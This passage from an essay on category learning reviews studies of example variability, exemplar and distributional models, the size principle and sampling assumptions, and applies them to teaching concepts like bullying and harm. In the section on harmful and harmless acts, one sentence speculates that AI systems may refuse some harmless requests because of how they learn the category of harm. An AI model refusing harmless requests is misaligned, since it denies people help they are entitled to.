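More examples did help with real categories. Gorman describes four experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues in which people learned kinds of bird from either a few examples repeated many times or many examples repeated a few times. Those who saw more examples were better at classifying birds they hadn't seen. Nosofsky and colleagues found the same for ten kinds of rock. With the same number of trials, people who studied nine examples of each kind classified new rocks better than people who studied three.

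Rock and bird categories may have subtypes, unlike dot-pattern categories. A dot-pattern category has one centre with its members scattered evenly around it, so five examples already give a fair idea of where the centre is. But three pieces of granite might all be pink, leaving out the grey kind. Hu and Nosofsky (2024) also suggested that varied training might help with categories with a more complex structure than the ones they used.

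### Learning what to ignore

Variety can also help when it affects features that have nothing to do with the category. Pelzl (2025), in *High variability orthographic training*, taught 24 Chinese characters to 190 American students who knew no Chinese. Everybody saw each character six times along with its English meaning. Half of the students saw all the characters in a single typeface, and the other half saw them in three, so they had a third as much practice with each. Pelzl then tested both groups on a familiar typeface and on one that neither had seen:

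| Training | Correct meanings, familiar typeface | Correct meanings, new typeface | Time to pick out a character, familiar typeface | Time to pick out a character, new typeface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typeface | 82.6% | 64.3% | 1.24 seconds | 1.81 seconds |
| Three typefaces | 77.4% | 69.1% | 1.37 seconds | 1.62 seconds |

In the timed test, students had to pick the character they had learned over a similar-looking one. Students trained with one typeface were faster in that typeface, but slower in a new one, than students whose training was varied. The results for meanings followed the same pattern, but the two groups differed by only about one word in twelve or less, which could have arisen by chance. Overall, both groups remembered about 73 per cent of the meanings, so varied training hardly changed how much students learned, but it made what they learned less dependent on the typeface.

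Some of the benefit may have come from having seen a similar typeface before. In an exploratory analysis, students who had trained only on Hei, a plain modern typeface, did better than the three-typeface group on Yuan, a rounded typeface that resembles Hei, but worse on one that imitates brushstrokes. A teacher who knew which typeface a student would meet could do well by teaching a similar one, but teaching three is safer when the teacher doesn't know.

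Research on learning speech sounds supports the same conclusion, although the evidence is weaker. In a typical study, Japanese speakers learn to tell the English "r" from "l" by listening to recordings of several people, whose voices differ in ways that don't affect which sound it is. Wang and Feng (2025), in *Driving factors of auditory category learning success*, combined the results of 111 experiments, which had 4,521 participants in total. Experiments that used more speakers, or put the sounds in more different contexts, tended to report larger improvements. But the amount of practice explained 37 per cent of the differences in improvement between experiments, while measures of variety together explained 19 per cent. Experiments that repeated their recordings also reported larger improvements than those that never did.

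Wang and Feng compared separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain some of this. Those with more varied contexts also tended to give learners more explicit instruction. Improvement meant doing better after training than before, which isn't the same as doing well with new voices. Wang and Feng also found signs that journals had published mainly the successes, and correcting for this reduced their estimate of the average improvement by about a third. Pelzl notes that a large attempt to replicate the original findings on "r" and "l" failed.

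These results are compatible with the ones on dot patterns because the two kinds of variety differ. A student who has seen the character for "water" in only one typeface can't tell whether the thickness of its strokes is part of the character. Seeing it in three typefaces shows that it isn't. In a dot pattern, the position of every dot matters, so moving the dots further doesn't reveal anything the learner can ignore and only makes the prototype harder to find.

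In their review, Raviv and colleagues similarly distinguish variety in features that matter for a task from variety in features that don't. In their example from machine learning, engineers rotate, recolour or partly cover pictures of a fox before training a network on them. The network learns more slowly at first but becomes better at recognizing foxes, because the direction an animal faces has nothing to do with whether it is a fox.

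This explanation still needs a direct test. None of these experiments varied both kinds of feature in the same task, and the tasks also differed in other ways. Pelzl points out that his characters were easy to tell apart, whereas the features that define the categories in the other experiments were often hard to find. His students could also read, so they already knew that a change of typeface doesn't change a word. A learner who doesn't know which features to ignore may benefit less from varied examples.

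### Learning concepts in ordinary life

A child who finds a category like "cup" confusing can keep meeting examples of it for years, not just for 270 trials with feedback after each one. Posner and Keele's procedure, in which people practised until they were good enough, is therefore closer to everyday learning than the experiments that corrected it. The later experiments show that people learn less per trial from scattered examples, but not that they end up with a worse concept.

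In everyday life, infants also see some examples of a category far more often than others. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, analysed pictures from head cameras worn by 14 infants during 87 mealtimes. They counted how often each infant saw particular bottles, bowls, cups, spoons, chairs, tables, doors and windows. On average, the object an infant saw most often made up 48 per cent of their encounters with its category, and the top three made up 78 per cent. Yet infants of about this age can already apply some common names to objects they have never seen.

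A single cup can provide a lot of variety. An infant sees it upright, upside down, half hidden and in the dishwasher, and two views of it can differ more than views of two different cups. Ramirez and colleagues found that each infant's views formed linked clusters of very similar images. When they built small artificial training sets with the same mixture of similar and dissimilar images, machine-learning systems trained on them could recognize new objects after little training. Mixing near and distant examples may not be enough, since students learning dot patterns in Hu and Nosofsky's study did no better with a mixture than with small shifts. Unlike the dot patterns, many of the infants' views show the same object, and seeing it from several angles could teach an infant that the angle doesn't matter.

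People's sense of how varied a category is can also change as they learn it. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, people rated how alike pictures of skin lesions looked before and after learning to diagnose ten types. Haemangiomas (growths of blood vessels) looked much more alike afterwards, while basal cell carcinomas looked slightly less alike. The number of different examples available for a type didn't predict the change. A category that looks very varied to a beginner may look fairly uniform to someone who has learned which features to compare.

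Applied to a concept such as bullying, these findings would favour starting with clear cases from many settings, such as a beating in a school corridor, a campaign of insults at an office and a stream of threats online. The setting would vary as the typeface does for letters, and the learner would find out that bullying doesn't require a playground. Borderline cases, such as a cutting joke between colleagues, would come later because they resemble the heavily distorted dot patterns. This is an inference from characters, sounds and dots, and it assumes that the teacher knows which features are irrelevant. Literate adults agree that typeface doesn't change which letter they are reading, but people disagree about whether a bully's intention matters, so a teacher who treats it as irrelevant is taking a side in that disagreement.

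## Does a variable category claim the borderline cases?

A learner who has studied clear cases of bullying and friendly banter will eventually encounter a joke that falls between them. If the examples of bullying were more varied than those of banter, the category variability effect would lead the learner to call the joke bullying. Psychologists have looked for this effect since the 1980s, using coins, pizzas, lines, tones and drawings of spiders, and some experiments found the opposite.

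In *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization*, the psychologist Lance Rips (1989) asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, about halfway between the largest quarter (a US 25-cent coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. Most people in one group said the object was more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, while most people in another group said it was more likely to be a pizza than a quarter.

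The second answer makes sense, because mints make every quarter the same size, while pizzas come in many sizes. But it is hard to explain with exemplar models, because if people judged only by similarity to remembered members, the two groups should have given the same answer.

Smith and Sloman (1994), in *Similarity- versus rule-based categorization*, found that people's judgements of membership and similarity differed only when they had to explain their choices aloud. Thinking aloud may prompt people to look for a rule they wouldn't otherwise use, such as "quarters are all the same size". *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* replied with an experiment in which nobody thought aloud. Knowing how some of a category's features cause others still affected people's judgements of membership much more than their judgements of similarity. This supports Rips's broader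 claim that membership is more than similarity, but it doesn't show how a category's variability affects membership.

Coins and pizzas are also familiar. Someone might decide that a three-inch object isn't a quarter because they know no mint would make one that wide, without thinking about how much pizzas vary. Later experimenters mostly taught people made-up categories instead, so that they could control what each person knew.

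### Where a distributional learner draws the boundary

Hsu and Griffiths (2010) used two categories of lines in *Effects of generative and discriminative learning on use of category variability*. Category A contains lines that are 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 pixels long. Category B contains lines of 300, 375, 450, 525 and 600 pixels. The midpoint of the gap between the categories is 225 pixels.

A distributional learner first estimates each category's average and spread. The average of A is 130 pixels, and its members lie 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 pixels from it. The mean squared distance is therefore 200, and the spread is √200, or about 14 pixels. The same steps give B an average of 450 pixels and a spread of about 106 pixels, 7.5 times A's spread.

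The learner then fits a bell-shaped (normal) curve to each category. The height of the curve at a given length shows how likely the category is to produce a line of about that length. For a category with average m and spread s, the height at length x is:

height = 1/(s√(2π)) × e^(−(x − m)²/(2s²))

If the two categories are equally common, the boundary falls where the curves are equally high. Setting the two heights equal and taking logarithms gives:

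(x − 130)²/400 − (x − 450)²/22,500 = ln 7.5 ≈ 2.01

The boundary between the two categories is at about 176 pixels, much closer to A than to B. A line of 225 pixels is 6.7 spreads from A's average but only 2.1 from B's, and B's curve is almost 90 million times as high there. Even if A were ten times as common as B, the boundary would move only to about 185 pixels.

The equation has a second solution, at about 72 pixels. A distributional learner would put any line shorter than that in B, even though every known member of B is longer than every known member of A. The lines in A are so alike that a 60-pixel line would be extremely unusual in A, and B's curve is wide enough to be higher at that length. So the varied category gets the unusual cases on both sides of the uniform one, including those in the gap between them.

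The result also depends on how the learner measures length. People notice a 10-pixel difference more easily between short lines than between long ones, so a logarithmic scale may better match how they see length. On that scale, B's spread is only 2.2 times A's, and the boundary falls at about 192 pixels.

### Why an exemplar model can give the opposite answer

An exemplar learner compares the 225-pixel line with each line it remembers. The lines in A are 75, 85, 95, 105 and 115 pixels away from it, and the lines in B are 75, 150, 225, 300 and 375 pixels away. The nearest line in each category is equally far away, but every other line in A is closer than its counterpart in B. A therefore has the larger total similarity, no matter how quickly similarity falls with distance.

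If similarity halves every 25 pixels, the totals are 0.39 for A and 0.14 for B. In the standard model, the chance of choosing a category is its share of the combined total, so the learner chooses A 73 per cent of the time. The boundary, where the totals are equal, is at about 243 pixels. The exemplar learner and the distributional learner therefore disagree about every line between 176 and 243 pixels.

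Both learners would put a line halfway between the two averages, at 290 pixels, in B, because it is only 10 pixels from the nearest member of B and 140 from the nearest member of A. Experiments that define "halfway" differently can therefore give different results without contradicting each other.

The same problem affects an early experiment by Fried and Holyoak (1984), in which people assigned some checkerboard patterns to a varied category even though the patterns were closer to the centre of a uniform one. Stewart and Chater point out that an exemplar model could predict this too, because a category with scattered members is likely to have one near a new pattern.

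An exemplar model can put the 225-pixel line in B if it scales each distance by the spread of the remembered member's category, as the model in *Modeling the Category Variability Effect in an Exemplar-Similarity Framework* (Seitz, Jarecki and Rieskamp, 2023) does. The line is 75 pixels from the nearest member of each category, but that distance is 5.3 times A's spread and only 0.7 times B's. So if people favour the varied category, they are probably taking its spread into account, though not necessarily by fitting bell curves.

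### Experiments that changed the spread

Cohen, Nosofsky and Zaki (2001) tried to change a category's spread while leaving its similarity to the borderline case almost the same. All participants learned that a 30-pixel line belonged to one category. For one group, the other category consisted of lines of 60 and 75 pixels. For a second group, it also included five longer lines, up to 150 pixels. Everyone then classified a 39-pixel line, which had looked roughly halfway between the 30- and 60-pixel lines in earlier tests.

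The longer lines differed so much from the 39-pixel line that they should have had almost no effect on an exemplar learner's choices. Yet the share of choices for the varied category rose from 29.5 per cent in the first group to 47.1 per cent in the second. Greater spread made people more likely to put the borderline case in the varied category, but even the second group chose the uniform category slightly more often.

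In a second experiment, with colours that varied in hue and brightness, people chose the varied category 63 per cent of the time. Perlman, Hahn and colleagues (2012) offer another possible explanation in *Further attempts to clarify the importance of category variability for categorization*. If people had put the middle colour in the uniform category, a straight line could not always have separated the two categories. Some may have chosen the varied category because it allowed a simpler boundary.

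Cohen and colleagues also suggested a way to rescue exemplar models. Outlying members of a varied category have few close neighbours of their own kind, so a learner who favours the varied category when in doubt will classify those members more accurately. This bias would explain Rips's result, because it would affect what people thought the round object was but not what they thought it resembled. Nosofsky and Johansen argued in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization* that a single exemplar model could account for many findings that other psychologists had taken as evidence of separate systems for rules and similarity.

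### Making the difference in spread obvious

Stewart and Chater tested whether people need to notice the difference in spread. Sixty-four students learned two categories of circles, each circle with a dot on its edge. The dot's position had a spread of 11 degrees in one category and 28 degrees in the other. Each category had eight examples, and the nearest examples of the two categories were 56 degrees apart. The students then classified a circle with its dot exactly in the middle of that gap.

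Half of the students saw the examples one at a time on a screen, guessed the category and then saw the right answer. The other half spent a minute studying a sheet that showed all the examples together. Within each half, some students also got a hint that one category had a wider spread of dots, although the hint didn't say which. The table gives the share of choices that went to the varied category:

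| How students saw the examples | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 25% | 37% |
| All together | 51% | 74% |

The students who saw examples one at a time clearly favoured the uniform category, with or without the hint. Only those who saw everything together and got the hint clearly favoured the varied one. The hint didn't make the students any better at learning the categories, so it seems to have changed how they used what they had learned.

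The experiment can't rule out either of two explanations. People may compare examples by default and switch to comparing spreads when the difference in spread is obvious. Or they may always think in terms of averages and spreads but be unable to judge spread well from examples that appear one at a time. In that case, someone who assumed that the two categories had equal spread would assign the middle circle to the uniform category, because its average was nearer.

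Perlman and colleagues tried to find out which features of the task mattered, using imaginary spiders that varied in body length and leg length. The test spider lay halfway between the two categories' averages, where both kinds of model favour the more varied category. In the first experiment, 22 students saw a printed table of the spiders' measurements, had to say which category varied more, and then classified the test spider. Nearly all put it in the more varied category. More than 100 students in a second experiment, some of whom also saw drawings, showed the same preference.

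In a third experiment, the researchers made the difference harder to notice. They showed 66 students drawings on separate cards, one at a time, and didn't ask which group varied more. They also changed the drawings so that differences in length were less obvious, and gave the uniform group a little variation of its own. These students tended to put the new spider in the uniform group, which neither kind of model predicts. Perlman and colleagues suspect that the students had learned the uniform group better.

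Showing the spiders one at a time doesn't explain the reversal by itself. In a fourth experiment, 40 students saw the original drawings one at a time but still answered the question about variability, and they favoured the varied group. When the researchers dropped the question in a fifth experiment, another 40 students also leaned towards the varied group, but the margin was small and could have been due to chance.

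### Describing the same task in two ways

A description of where the examples come from can also shift the boundary. Hsu and Griffiths taught their line categories to 24 students, telling them that the lines were signs used by two alien tribes. They told 12 that an alien from each tribe would appear and produce its own tribe's signs. They told the other 12 that a single alien translator would tell them which tribe each sign belonged to. Both groups saw the same lines in the same order.

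The first description encourages people to think about what sort of lines each tribe makes, as a distributional learner would. The second encourages them to look for a rule that gives the right labels. Someone looking for a rule doesn't need to know how much each tribe's signs vary, and could divide the gap in the middle.

As Hsu and Griffiths expected, students who had seen aliens produce the signs assigned more of the in-between lines to the varied category. The difference between the groups was clearest for lines of 216 and 233 pixels. Students with the translator switched categories at around 200 pixels. That may be where the middle of the gap appears to be, since long lines look less different from one another than they measure.

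Even the students in the first group favoured the varied category less strongly than the bell curves predict. They may have seen B's lengths as less varied than they were in pixels, or may not have assumed that lengths follow a bell curve. Some may also have ignored the story and looked for a rule.

### How dependable is the effect?

The most direct recent test found that most people ignored the difference in spread. Seitz and colleagues used simulations to find the cases on which an ordinary exemplar model and their spread-scaled version disagreed most. The ordinary model put these cases in the uniform category 74 per cent of the time, while the scaled version put them in the varied category 72 per cent of the time. Forty-three people then practised classifying shapes that combined a circle of varying size with a line at a varying angle, until they had got more than 90 of the last 100 right.

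Participants assigned 71 per cent of the test cases to the uniform category. The ordinary model best described 27 of the 43 people, and the scaled model best described seven. Even those seven chose the varied category only 55 per cent of the time. Two people seemed to be guessing, and the results for the remaining seven were unclear.

The layout of the categories may have contributed to this. The two categories had the same average, but the uniform one formed a compact group in the middle and the varied one lay around it. People may have learned what the compact group looked like and treated the varied one as "everything else". They would then have put a new shape in the compact group unless it looked very out of place there.

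An average can also hide opposite behavior. Yang and Wu (2014), in *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli*, taught people categories of musical tones and found three groups. One group put the middle tone in the varied category, and another put it in the uniform one. The third group's answer depended on which tone they had just heard. The first two groups were about the same size, so the average showed no effect.

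Stewart and Chater found similar differences when they taught 32 students two pairs of categories. The varied category had twice the spread of the uniform one in one pair and four times the spread in the other. For cases the same distance from the nearest examples, the average answers for the two pairs were almost identical. But 13 students changed their answers by more than chance would explain, seven towards the varied category and six away from it.

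A further experiment makes it doubtful that some people are exemplar learners and others are distributional learners. Stewart and Chater moved the far side of the varied category further away. Both models predicted that this would not change answers for the cases in the middle, but 19 of 32 students changed their answers, and 15 of them shifted away from the varied category.

An individual's answers can be inconsistent too. Simulations in *Disentangling Perceptual and Process-Related Sources of Behavioral Variability in Categorization* (Seitz, Jarecki and colleagues, 2025) show that small errors in perceiving a case matter most near the boundary, where they can change which category a person chooses. Someone who chooses each category half the time may have no preference, or may have a preference that these errors obscure. The paper suggests asking people how likely a case is to belong to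 each category, which would reveal more than their choice alone.

The category variability effect is real, but it does not appear consistently. People favour the varied category most reliably when the difference in spread is obvious and something prompts them to think about it. When examples come one at a time with no comment, as they often do in ordinary life, people may well favour the uniform category. The studies are fairly small, and most tested students on simple shapes or sounds, so it is uncertain how far they apply to moral concepts.

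### Harmful and harmless acts

What these models predict for harm depends on whether the harmful or the harmless examples are more varied. Suppose that a new act lies midway between the nearest harmful and harmless examples:

| The examples | A distributional learner calls the act | A standard exemplar learner calls the act |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts varied, harmless acts uniform | Harmful | Harmless |
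| Harmful acts uniform, harmless acts varied | Harmless | Harmful |

A school might teach pupils about harm with examples of beatings, thefts, threats and online abuse, but illustrate harmless behaviour only with polite conversation. A distributional learner would then tend to count teasing as harmful. It might also count an unusual act of kindness as harmful, because an act very unlike polite conversation could seem more likely to belong to the broader category, as the 60-pixel line did. If AI systems learn this way, that could be one reason they refuse some harmless requests.

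If the school instead used only beatings as examples of harm, and chatting, wrestling, arguing and practical jokes as examples of harmless behaviour, the same learner would tend to count teasing as harmless. It would probably also miss new kinds of harm, such as blackmail, because they look nothing like a beating. An exemplar learner would make the opposite mistake about teasing in each school, as long as the teasing was midway between the nearest examples.

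The second school may be closer to everyday life. "Harmless" covers everything from baking bread to singing in a choir, so it could easily be the more varied category, even if harmful acts vary widely too. The prediction depends on the spread of the examples the learner has met, which a teacher can choose. The examples must also vary in the same respect in which the new case differs from them. Examples of harm that differ in where they happened but are all severe wouldn't lead a distributional learner to count a mild act as harmful.

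The experiments suggest that people would behave more like the distributional learner if they saw the examples side by side and heard that harm takes many forms. They would probably behave less like it if somebody labelled acts one at a time as harmful or harmless, as the alien translator did with the signs. Both predictions apply to a fixed set of examples, and adding more could move the boundary again.

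## Do more examples widen a category or narrow it?

Suppose a teacher shows a class four examples of bullying, then eight more, none milder than the first four. The pupils might become quicker to call a borderline joke bullying, because they remember more cases that resemble it, or slower, because none of the twelve examples was as mild as the joke. Psychologists have found both reactions. The reaction seems to depend on whether people are learning one category or two, and on how they think the examples were chosen.

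### The size principle

The second reaction follows from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. Here each hypothesis h is a set of cases that might turn out to be the category. After seeing the examples X, a learner's belief in h is:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

P(h) is how plausible h was beforehand, and P(X | h) is the chance of getting these examples if h is the true category. Suppose that the examples come from the category at random. If h has size |h|, each example has a probability of 1/|h|, so n examples have a probability of 1/|h|^n. If h leaves out any of the examples, the probability is zero. For two hypotheses that both contain all the examples, the comparison is:

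P(h₁ | X) / P(h₂ | X) = P(h₁) / P(h₂) × (|h₂| / |h₁|)^n

Under the size principle, examples favour the smaller of two categories that both fit them, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose that a teacher scores incidents from 0 to 100 for severity, and a pupil thinks that bullying covers either everything from 70 up or everything from 10 up. The second range is three times as large. If the pupil starts out undecided and every example scores at least 70, the narrower range is 3 times as likely as the wider one after one example, 81 times after four and 531,441 times after twelve. If bullying went down to 10, about two-thirds of the examples should have scored below 70, so twelve in a row scoring at least 70 would be very unlikely. The same reasoning works for rules, including moral ones, if a rule's size is the number of cases it covers.

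### How far beyond the examples

A real learner has to consider many possible ranges. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, used the example of healthy insulin levels, which have both a minimum and a maximum. Suppose that n healthy people have levels spanning a range r, and a new person's level is a distance d beyond the nearest of them. On Tenenbaum's assumptions, the chance that the new level is also healthy is:

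1 / (1 + d/r)^(n−1)

To derive this, let a and b be the distances by which a possible range extends below and above the examples, so its size is r + a + b. The learner gives it a weight of 1/(r + a + b)^(n+1). Each of the n examples contributes one factor of 1/(r + a + b), and the last factor comes from a starting belief that favours no particular location or scale. Adding up the weights for every a and b gives 1/(n(n−1)r^(n−1)). The ranges that also contain the new level extend at least d beyond the examples on its side, and their weights add up to the same expression with r + d in place of r. Dividing the second total by the first gives the formula, which needs at least two different examples. It also assumes that the category is a single unbroken range with sharp edges, and that examples are equally likely to come from anywhere in it.

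For a case 5 units beyond the examples, the formula gives these chances:

| Number of examples | Examples span 10 units | Examples span 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

More varied examples widen the category, while more examples within the same range narrow it. Suppose a learner accepts any case with at least an even chance of belonging to the category. After two examples, the learner would accept cases beyond them by up to the full width of their range, but after ten examples spanning the same range, by only 8 per cent of that width.

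If the examples are random, though, adding more also tends to extend the range. Two examples span a third of the category's true width on average, and a learner who adds that distance at each end gets the full width. Ten examples span 82 per cent on average, and the learner adds smaller margins that bring the total to about 95 per cent. The learner's category stays about the same size on average, and the extra examples mainly make its edges more accurate. The category shrinks only if new examples keep falling inside the old range.

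With several independent features, the chances for each feature multiply. Suppose five healthy people have insulin levels spanning 10 units and cholesterol levels spanning 20. A new person has a 0.20 chance of also being healthy if only their insulin is 5 units outside the group's range, and a 0.41 chance if only their cholesterol is. If both are 5 units outside, the chance is 0.08.

Tenenbaum tested six people on 216 screens of dots. Each dot stood for a person with healthy insulin and cholesterol levels, and participants drew a rectangle around the levels they thought were healthy. Each screen had between 2 and 50 dots, which participants knew were chosen at random. They extended their rectangles further past the dots when the dots were more spread out, and less far when there were more dots, as the formula predicts. With only a few dots, however, increasing an already large spread had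 less effect than predicted. The screen had a fixed size, so participants could guess roughly how large a rectangle was likely to be. A version of the model that included a typical rectangle size fitted their answers very well.

People could behave this way without calculating probabilities. In *Self-organizing maps and generalization*, Gliozzi and Plunkett (2018) reproduced both effects with a network of nine units that adjust to resemble the examples they receive. The network judges a new case by comparing its distance from the nearest unit with the network's largest error on the examples. Six examples between 50 and 60 produced smaller errors than two examples at 50 and 60, so the network generalized less to cases outside the range. Examples at 30 and 60 produced larger errors, so it generalized more.

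### The opposite prediction

For an exemplar learner, each added example of bullying can only increase a case's total similarity to bullying. Suppose a joke is as similar to four examples of bullying as to four of banter, and the learner calls it bullying half the time. If the learner then sees eight more examples of bullying that are as similar to the joke as the first four, the total for bullying triples and the learner calls the joke bullying 75 per cent of the time.

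An exemplar learner who has seen only examples of bullying needs some other standard of comparison, such as a fixed threshold for a new case's total similarity to those examples. More examples then make the total more likely to pass the threshold, so the category widens again. If the threshold rises in proportion to the number of examples, their number may make no difference.

In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) compared the two predictions using rectangles with a line inside. The line's position or height determined the category. Some people saw four examples of category A and others saw twelve, but both sets ran from 21 to 43 per cent of the way along the scale. In one experiment, people also saw four examples of category B, between 73 and 87 per cent. In another, they saw only category A. The examples stayed on screen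 while people judged new cases, so nobody had to remember them.

The table shows how seeing twelve examples of A instead of four changed people's answers about cases between 45 and 70 per cent:

| Categories shown | Question | Change in answers favouring A |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Is this in the category? | 13.3 points lower |
| A only | How likely is it to be in the category? | 12.4 points lower |
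| A and B | Which category is this in? | 7.4 points higher |
| A and B | How likely is it to be in A? | 2.0 points higher, which could be chance |

More examples led people to narrow a category when it was the only one, as the size principle predicts. When people had to choose between two categories, they widened the one with more examples, as an exemplar model predicts. The evidence for widening is weaker because the effect appeared clearly only when people had to choose.

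The narrowing may also be somewhat exaggerated. The analysis of the one-category experiment excluded 109 people who rejected too many cases inside the range of the examples. A cautious person might be more likely to do that after seeing four scattered examples than after seeing twelve. If so, the four-example group lost more of its cautious members. That group ended with 125 people and the twelve-example group with 175, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

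### When one category excludes the other

If every case must go into one of two categories, narrowing one widens the other. A pupil who must call each joke either bullying or banter can't call fewer jokes bullying without calling more of them banter. Someone learning a single category can narrow it without widening another, because rejecting a case doesn't commit them to any other label.

People seem to assume that categories exclude one another even when nobody tells them so. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, taught people about two imaginary minerals, shown as a lighter and a darker grey square. Some participants learned each mineral's category, such as "Agog" or "Bugi". Others learned which outcome, given the same names, each mineral led to in a laboratory. Everyone then rated how likely each of eight shades of grey was to be, or lead to, "Agog", and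 separately "No Agog".

In the category group, the two sets of ratings were close to mirror images, as if a mineral that wasn't Agog had to be the other kind. This group's ratings also changed more sharply between the two learned shades than the outcome group's did. In the outcome group, the two sets mirrored each other less closely, and the ratings for "No Agog" changed more gradually from shade to shade. Lee and colleagues suggest that people see the absence of an outcome as open-ended, since something else might happen or nothing at all.

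The wording of the question mattered too. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues asked some people to compare the two possibilities and others to judge only one. People who judged only one were more likely to give their highest ratings near the shade they had learned, while those who compared the two more often followed a rule such as "the darker, the more Agog" and rated the most extreme shade highest. The researchers think this could help explain why Hendrickson's team got different results from choices and ratings. But Lee's team gave people only one example of each category, so we can't tell from their study how more examples would change the boundary.

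A teacher can present harm either way, by asking pupils to sort acts into two categories ("Is this harmful or harmless?") or to predict an outcome ("Will this hurt someone?"). If pupils respond as people did to the minerals, the first question would encourage them to draw a sharper line between harmful and harmless acts, while the second would leave them more uncertain about acts unlike any they have seen.

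### What counterexamples add

A single counterexample can narrow a category as much as several more examples. In Tenenbaum's model, the learner gives zero probability to any range that contains a known non-member. If the learner has seen two healthy insulin levels 10 units apart, it gives a 0.67 chance that a level 5 units above the higher one is also healthy. Learning that a level 8 units above the higher one is unhealthy lowers that chance to 0.25. Without the counterexample, it would take two or three more healthy levels within the original range to lower the chance that much. The counterexample's position matters, though, because a counterexample above the range leaves the bottom uncertain.

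Friendly teasing is therefore a useful example for a teacher if it closely resembles bullying. An obviously harmless act, such as baking bread, would rule out few of the boundaries pupils are seriously considering.

Counterexamples usually make people less willing to extend a property to new cases. *How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a robust finding, but also reports exceptions that depended on how people thought the evidence had come about.

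In *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, Bosch found that more varied contrasting cases made people less willing to extend a property when only some members of the target group had it, but made no difference when every member did. A teacher who has been consistent about what counts as bullying may therefore be able to show many kinds of harmless behaviour without making pupils doubt the concept.

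### How the learner thinks somebody chose the examples

The size principle depends on the examples being drawn from the category itself, which psychologists call strong sampling. For example, a parent might teach "ball" by bringing out only balls. If the parent instead picks up toys at random and says whether each one is a ball, that is weak sampling. The choice of toy then doesn't depend on what "ball" means, so learning that a toy is a ball rules out meanings that exclude it but doesn't favour narrow meanings over broad ones.

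People may also believe something between the two assumptions, and *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* allows for this by mixing them. Suppose the pupil who is undecided about severity thinks each example is equally likely to have come from the bullying category or from the whole 100-point scale. Each severe example then favours the narrower range by a factor of about 2 instead of 3. After twelve examples, the factor is about 5,600 instead of 531,441.

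In *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories* (Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2013), people saw temperatures at which bacteria had survived in food. Some people heard that scientists had picked out temperatures where the bacteria were alive, which suggests strong sampling. Others heard that an automatic process had tested various temperatures. The first group thought the bacteria less likely to survive at new temperatures, whether people were learning about one kind or two.

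Going from three to six examples changed people's answers only slightly. But in a further experiment with the scientists' story and many more examples, people narrowed the range considerably, even with two kinds of bacteria. This conflicts with the widening that Hendrickson and colleagues found later. One possible reason is that Vong's participants rated only one kind of bacteria and could suppose that some temperatures killed both, whereas people choosing between A and B couldn't answer "neither".

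Hendrickson and colleagues tested the effect of such stories on their own two-category task. One group heard that sixteen objects would be picked at random from a catalogue, then saw twelve from A and four from B. They chose A for in-between cases more often than people who had seen four of each, which makes sense if A is the more common category. Another group saw the same sixteen objects but heard that a helpful teacher had picked eight of the A examples. They answered almost identically to people who had seen only four of each.

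The helpful-teacher story removed the widening, but it didn't produce the narrowing that strong sampling predicts. Hendrickson and colleagues suggest that the story may not have been convincing enough. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) also found that people followed the size principle more often, though still not consistently, when they explicitly knew the examples came from the category.

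Expecting future cases to vary can widen a category even when the examples stay the same. In *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning*, Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman (2024) found that people applied what they had learned more broadly when instructions led them to expect more varied cases. People also did so when they expected to use what they had learned further in the future, and a separate experiment showed that people expect more variety in the distant future than in the near future. Participants were learning to predict outcomes, so the effect on categories could differ. Still, a teacher who tells a class that bullying takes many forms may help pupils recognize more of them from the same examples.

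A teacher who presents twelve beatings as a representative sample of bullying gives pupils a reason to think that insults don't count. Adding an insult to the examples would correct this, and explaining where the examples came from could also help. If pupils know that the twelve beatings are what a playground supervisor happened to see, they have no reason to conclude that online abuse isn't bullying.

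## How varied are the things people call harmful or unfair?

What a learner can infer from examples of harm depends on how varied harmful acts are. A few striking cases aren't enough to show that variety. Psychologists have measured parts of it, mostly while studying something else, and their results differ a good deal between moral concepts.

### One template or several foundations?

The variety of harms depends partly on how harm is defined. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) define it as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable "patient", the one on the receiving end. They argue that people apply this template automatically. For example, when people read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl and she cried, they conclude that he acted immorally, even though "gish" isn't a word.

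On this view, harm is a matter of degree. An act seems more harmful the clearer it is that the agent meant it, that the victim can suffer and that the agent caused the damage. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face scores high on all three, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant scores low. Recommending a salad with peanuts to poison an allergic opponent seems worse than saying nothing when he orders it himself, because it is clearer who caused the damage.

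Moral Foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, divides morality into several kinds of concern, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, someone who condemns flag-burning may be reacting to disloyalty without thinking that anyone was hurt. Schein and Gray reply that the foundations are only labels for different sorts of values, just as genres are labels for different sorts of music.

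Much of the dispute is about "harmless wrongs", such as consensual incest. Haidt has argued that people condemn such acts first and look for victims afterwards. Schein and Gray reply that researchers decided these acts were harmless, but their participants saw plenty of harm in them. Schein and Gray also hold, however, that judging an act immoral makes it look harmful. Both sides can therefore explain why people see harm in acts they condemn, so that finding alone can't show which judgement came first.

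Schein and Gray also report that when asked to name something morally wrong, more than 90 per cent of people name a harm such as murder or abuse. This is good evidence of what comes to mind first, but weak evidence of what else people consider wrong. Most people asked to name a bird wouldn't say "penguin", even though penguins are birds.

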